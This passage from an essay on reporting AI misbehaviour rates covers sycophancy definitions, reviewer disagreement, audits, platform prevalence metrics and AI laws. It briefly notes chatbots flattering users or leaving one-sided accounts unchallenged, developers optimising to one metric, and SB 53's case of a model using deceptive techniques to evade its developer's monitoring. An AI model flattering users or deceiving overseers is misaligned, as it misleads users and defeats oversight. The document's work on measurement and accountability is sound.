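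The experiments also mainly measured trust, and a reader can trust a range while misunderstanding it. Somebody who sees "1.0% to 2.3%" may assume the true rate is probably near the middle, when no listed definition gives a rate there. A study could test for this by showing people the same results as a single number, as a range and as two labeled rates, then asking them what the rate would be under each definition.

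Who publishes the number may also matter. Participants in the experiments on numerical ranges mostly read official statistics or research findings. A company reporting on its own product has an interest in the result, and its critics may read a wide range as evasion. Readers who still trust a statistics office when it reports a range might not trust OpenAI when it does the same.

### The case for a single headline number

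People remember single numbers. NPR was still quoting 0.15% ten months after OpenAI published it, and a table of rates under four definitions seems unlikely to be quoted for that long.

A single number also makes it easier to hold a company to account. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months to a year, so that people could see whether its changes had reduced the harms. That comparison only works if the measure stays the same. A company known for one number has to explain itself when that number gets worse, because it can't point instead to whichever of a dozen measures improved.

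The most practical argument for choosing a headline figure is that if the publisher doesn't, someone who knows the data less well will. For example, OpenAI published three user rates, and Gizmodo added them up to get nearly three million people.

The October figures show the weakness of the first argument. The 0.15% figure stayed the same, but within days its description changed from "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" to "planning to take their own lives". People who remember the figure but not what it counts will compare it with figures that count something else.

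Published rates can be compared only if the measurement stays the same, and reporting a single number doesn't guarantee that. OpenAI's forecasts for harassment fell by 85% between two system cards, mostly because of changes in the measurement or the sampled conversations. A reader who saw only the two figures would have taken the drop for a large improvement in the model.

A developer can also easily evade a single number by changing the definition behind it, or by training the model on that definition and neglecting behavior it leaves out. In the invented recount, a developer could cut undeserved praise to zero while the model still left a one-sided account unchallenged in 1.9% of conversations.

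The argument from accountability is still a good one when the same people apply the same rubric every year, because the direction of change is what matters then. It is much weaker when the public relies on the number to learn how common sycophancy or deception is. A headline can include its definition in a few extra words. "Undeserved praise in 1.0% of conversations" is nearly as easy to remember as "1.0% sycophantic", and much harder to mistake for a count of something else.

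## What a developer's or auditor's report should contain

The report should contain the rubric, the votes and the rates under other definitions, because a headline has no room for them. To decide what to include, a developer can imagine a reader who disagrees with one of its choices, such as counting requested tarot readings as misbehavior. That reader should be able to find the choice and work out roughly what the rate would be without it.

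| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The definition, in the sentence that gives the number | Readers supply their own meaning of "sycophantic" |
| The unit and the denominator | Readers take a share of messages for a share of users |
| The full rubric and the exact version of any judge model | Nobody can repeat the count |
| Who the reviewers were and who paid them | Readers can't tell whose standards the votes reflect |
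| The distribution of votes | A 3–2 split looks like a unanimous verdict |
| Rates under named rival definitions, with their overlap | One reading of the word seems to be the only one |
| Sampling error, stated separately | The confidence interval seems to cover everything |
| Example cases near the line | Readers can't see how reviewers applied the rubric |
| Changes since the last report | A new rubric looks like a change in the model |

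The report should define what counts as misbehavior in the same sentence as the rate, because reporters copy sentences without the footnotes. If a judge model labeled the cases, the report should also include the model's measured error rates and identify whose labels served as the reference.

The developer shouldn't handpick the borderline cases it publishes, because it could choose ones where the objection looks silly. It can instead draw a dozen at random from the conversations the reviewers disagreed on and say whether each was counted as misbehavior. Real conversations may identify people even after editing, so the developer may have to publish invented versions, which it should also show to reviewers. If the reviewers split 3–2 on the original but all five agree on the invented version, the rewriting has removed whatever made the case hard.

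### Two statements about the same chatbot

Suppose a developer has the counts from the recount of 10,000 conversations: 100 with undeserved praise, 230 with an unchallenged one-sided account, and 40 with both. A poor statement would be:

> Our chatbot was sycophantic in just 1.0% of conversations (95% confidence interval: 0.8% to 1.2%).

Here is a better one, with invented details about the reviewers and an earlier report:

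> In 10,000 conversations sampled at random from October, the chatbot praised something more than it deserved in 1.0%, left a one-sided account unchallenged in 2.3%, and did both in 0.4%. People disagree about which of these behaviors is sycophancy, so we give no single sycophancy rate. Sampling error is about ±0.2 percentage points for the first rate and ±0.3 for the second, not including disagreement among reviewers. Five freelance reviewers, paid by us, read every conversation, and we counted those where at least three said yes. All five said yes in 35 of the 100 conversations counted for praise and 60 of the 230 counted for unchallenged accounts. Another 210 conversations for praise and 480 for unchallenged accounts got only one or two yes votes. We changed the rubric for unchallenged accounts in August. Our March report gave 2.1% under the old rubric, and the new one gives 3.0% for the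 same conversations. The appendix has both rubrics, all the votes and 12 borderline cases.

Every figure in the short statement is correct, but a reader can conclude only that something was counted at about 1%. A couples therapist might take 1.2% as the upper limit on how often the chatbot sides too readily with one partner, when the developer's own count was 2.3%.

The therapist can take the 2.3% from the longer statement. Someone who thinks a single objection is enough can calculate a rate of 7.1% for unchallenged accounts (230 plus 480, out of 10,000). A reader who remembers the March report will also learn that the rate fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, rather than rising from 2.1% as it had appeared to. The first sentence contains both definitions and both rates because most people will read no further.

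### What an auditor can add

A report can't prove that its reviewers applied the rubric fairly, but an auditor can test this by having other reviewers, whom the developer didn't choose, relabel some of the same conversations without seeing the original votes. A simple random sample would include few cases of a rare behavior. If the original reviewers found undeserved praise in 100 of 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 of those 100. It is better to relabel all 100, plus a random 1,000 of the other 9,900.

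Suppose the new reviewers confirm all 100 and find 10 more among the 1,000. Then about 1% of the 9,900 would count by their reading, and the overall rate would double to about 2%. An estimate based on ten cases is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 1.5% to 2.8%, is well above the published 1.0%. The auditor should then show the 10 to the original reviewers. If they agree that they missed the praise, the published rate was too low by the developer's own definition. If they stand by their votes, the two panels read the rubric differently and the report should include both rates.

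The auditor can leave a dated copy of the list of rival definitions with a third party to prove that it was written before the results came in. It makes sense to withhold one definition from the developer until the model is finished, so that nobody can train the model to satisfy them all.

Finally, an auditor can check whether the developer published the definition that gives the lowest rate. With four reasonable definitions, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so a single case means little. If it happens for each of six kinds of misbehavior, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability would be about 1 in 4,000 if the choices were unrelated. But a careful developer might also prefer narrow definitions, which give low rates, because reviewers can apply them more consistently.

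Old drafts of the rubric are better evidence of whether the developer revised it to lower the rate. Anthropic revised its grading instructions several times before it published the 9% sycophancy rate, as any careful developer would. An auditor with access to such drafts could use each one to grade the same conversations. Correcting honest mistakes would probably raise the rate in some drafts and lower it in others. If every revision lowered the rate, the auditor should ask why.

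A developer announcing an improvement looks best under whichever definition shows the largest drop in misbehavior, and that may be one with a high starting rate rather than the one that gives the lowest rate.

### Access to private conversations

An auditor needs to relabel conversations that people wrote without expecting a stranger to read them. The most thorough arrangement is for the auditor's reviewers to work inside the developer's systems, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only counts. This still exposes the conversations to more readers, and the developer has to be willing or legally obliged to allow it.

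Alternatively, the auditor can send the developer a rubric, have the developer's judge model apply it, and get back only the totals. No outsider reads the conversations, but the auditor has to trust the judge. The auditor can partly check it by mixing in synthetic conversations whose labels the auditor already knows. A judge that catches 45 of 50 planted cases is at least following the rubric, although planted cases tend to be more blatant than real ones.

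The auditor can also use conversations that people have donated or made public. Rates from these conversations may not apply to ordinary use, but the auditor can still measure how far two definitions diverge and how often reviewers disagree. That may be enough to show that a published definition is unusually narrow.

### How social media companies report prevalence

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years, and outsiders have assessed some of them. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) bases prevalence on views, as Pinterest does. At least two people label each sampled item, and a third breaks any tie. Meta therefore has the data to calculate how often reviewers disagreed in each category and could publish that share with almost no extra work.

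Three outside assessments examined different parts of such figures:

| Assessment | Examined | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group on Facebook's metrics, 2019 | Methods, confidential documents, detailed counts | User data, individual labels |
| MIT's Arnold Barnett on YouTube, 2021 | Sampling and statistics | Quality of reviewers' labels, underlying data, code |
| Ernst & Young on Meta, 2022 | Internal controls and calculations | Policies, labeling |

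Ernst & Young, the accounting firm, concluded that Meta had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly, by Meta's own criteria. The firm expressly gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether staff had labeled content correctly. Meta (2022) describes computing each metric at least twice, with separate programs, to catch errors in combining the data. This precaution is sensible, but it would not reveal wrong labels because both calculations use the same labels.

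The 2019 group came closest to questioning the definitions. Its members were independent academics, though Princeton SPIA (2019) notes that Facebook paid them, as is standard for such boards. The group found the metrics reasonable and similar to official crime statistics, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019). The group also made 15 recommendations, two of which directly concern disputed labels.

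One recommendation was to publish accuracy rates. Plumb (2019), in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, replied for Facebook that accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people might disagree about whether some "ambiguous" content breaks the rules. Clearer policies would reduce such content but never eliminate it, so Facebook was looking for a measure that would remain valid whether or not it was included. An obvious candidate would have been to count the ambiguous items both ways, as case-by-case bounds do. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) now gives a precision of around 91% for enforcement on Facebook, so about one action in eleven was a mistake. Calculating that figure still requires a correct answer for every post, including the ambiguous ones.

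The other recommendation was to compare reviewers' judgments with users' interpretations of the rules. Facebook declined because its research showed that users often don't know or understand the rules. That is a good reason not to treat users' interpretations as correct, but a weaker reason not to publish how far they differ from reviewers' judgments, since users are the people reading the figure.

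#### When the policy changes

An audit that accepts the company's policy as given can't show what happens when the policy changes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in 2025 to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. That May, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas. But prevalence doesn't include posts that the rules no longer forbid, so it can't show whether people saw more of the posts that the old rules banned. Labeling the new sample under the old policy as well would show this.

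Changes in labeling can matter as much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports a rise in nudity and sexual activity on Instagram from 0.06%–0.07% of views to 0.09%–0.11%, and attributes it to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Meta was right to explain this, since many readers would otherwise have blamed Instagram's users or its filters. The report also says that AI tools will help measure prevalence in future reports, which could shift the figures again.

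#### YouTube's violative view rate

Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking the site's rules, excluding spam. For the first quarter of 2021, the rate was 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Barnett (2021) assessed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, which Google commissioned and paid for. Barnett found the sampling "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound" and concluded that there is very little uncertainty about the level of violations on YouTube.

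That conclusion covers only sampling error. Barnett did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions, although he thought YouTube's safeguards, such as letting reviewers consult experienced colleagues, made errors unlikely. Such safeguards help reviewers apply YouTube's rules as YouTube intends, but they can't show whether anyone else would count the same videos as violations. As the NZ Herald pointed out when YouTube launched the metric, the rate may fall if the company simply judges fewer videos to be violations.

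#### Error rates under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this reporting compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates that online platforms must use. Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation (precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is another name for sensitivity). They must also describe how they calculated these numbers and give a measure of users' exposure to forbidden content, such as its share of views.

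Platforms must report any substantive change in how they define or calculate a number, and the largest ones must break down accuracy by language. Both requirements would suit AI companies well. But "forbidden" includes whatever breaks a platform's own terms, so two platforms can fill in the same template with rates that measure different things. Platforms also don't have to report how accurate their human reviewers are.

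#### A dispute over which measure to publish

In a lawsuit over harm to teenagers, US states accused Meta of promoting a flattering metric on the prevalence of harmful experiences "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view" (quoted in MLex, *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments*, 2025).

A view-based rate and a survey can conflict without either being wrong. If 0.05% of views show forbidden content, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one forbidden post that week (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, if the posts are spread evenly). People may also report being harmed by posts that break no rule. The states complained that Meta had both measures and publicized only one.

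No court will now rule on that claim in the states' case, because Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The settlement gives an independent auditor access to raw data and internal documents, far more than the earlier assessors had. However, the auditor's task is to check the new protections for teenagers, and its reports will apparently be confidential.

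### What AI rules ask for

None of the main AI rules appears to require publishing how often a model is sycophantic or deceptive, or how much reviewers disagreed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so developers must decide what to report. It also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would rarely cover a misleadingly low sycophancy rate.

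New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If those auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, they will test the procedure but accept the definitions, as Ernst & Young did. A developer could at least make its definitions auditable by writing them into the framework.

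The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for more evidence. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including random samples of inputs and outputs from their evaluations. Officials could use these samples to judge some cases themselves, but the public sees at most a summary. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on benchmark tests that comes closest to calling for a definition. It advises evaluators to state what they want to measure and to report statistical uncertainty. This guidance is also voluntary, and it covers benchmarks, which usually have an answer key, unlike conversations about a breakup.

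### What candor costs

Full reporting is expensive if people do the labeling. Five reviewers reading 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would need 2,500 hours, or $100,000 at $40 an hour. A cheaper design collects one vote on every conversation and four more on 500 of them, including all those that first received a yes. This takes 600 hours and $24,000, and still shows how much the reviewers disagreed, though less precisely. Adding rival definitions costs less than adding reviewers.

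Publishing a figure such as 2.3% carries legal risk, because plaintiffs could quote it and use each borderline case as an exhibit. Withholding figures carries legal risk too. In 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children. PBS reports that the allegations the jury considered included Meta's failure to disclose what it knew about the prevalence of content about teen suicide. A developer that publishes its rates under every definition it has tried is harder to accuse of hiding the worst rate.

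The most serious risk may be commercial. If one company reports 1.0% and 2.3% while a competitor reports only its own 1.0%, the more open company looks worse even if the two chatbots behave identically. Experiments suggest that giving a range reduces trust in a publisher only slightly, but they didn't compare a company that gives a range with a competitor that gives only the lower figure.

A rule that applies to every company would remove this disadvantage. Similarly, about $5 billion of the payment in Meta's settlement and some of its tighter limits on teenagers' use depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent terms. An outside auditor could achieve much the same without a law by applying one list of definitions to several companies' models. Until then, a candid developer can publish its rate under its competitor's definition beside the rate under its own, so that reporters can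 quote comparable figures.
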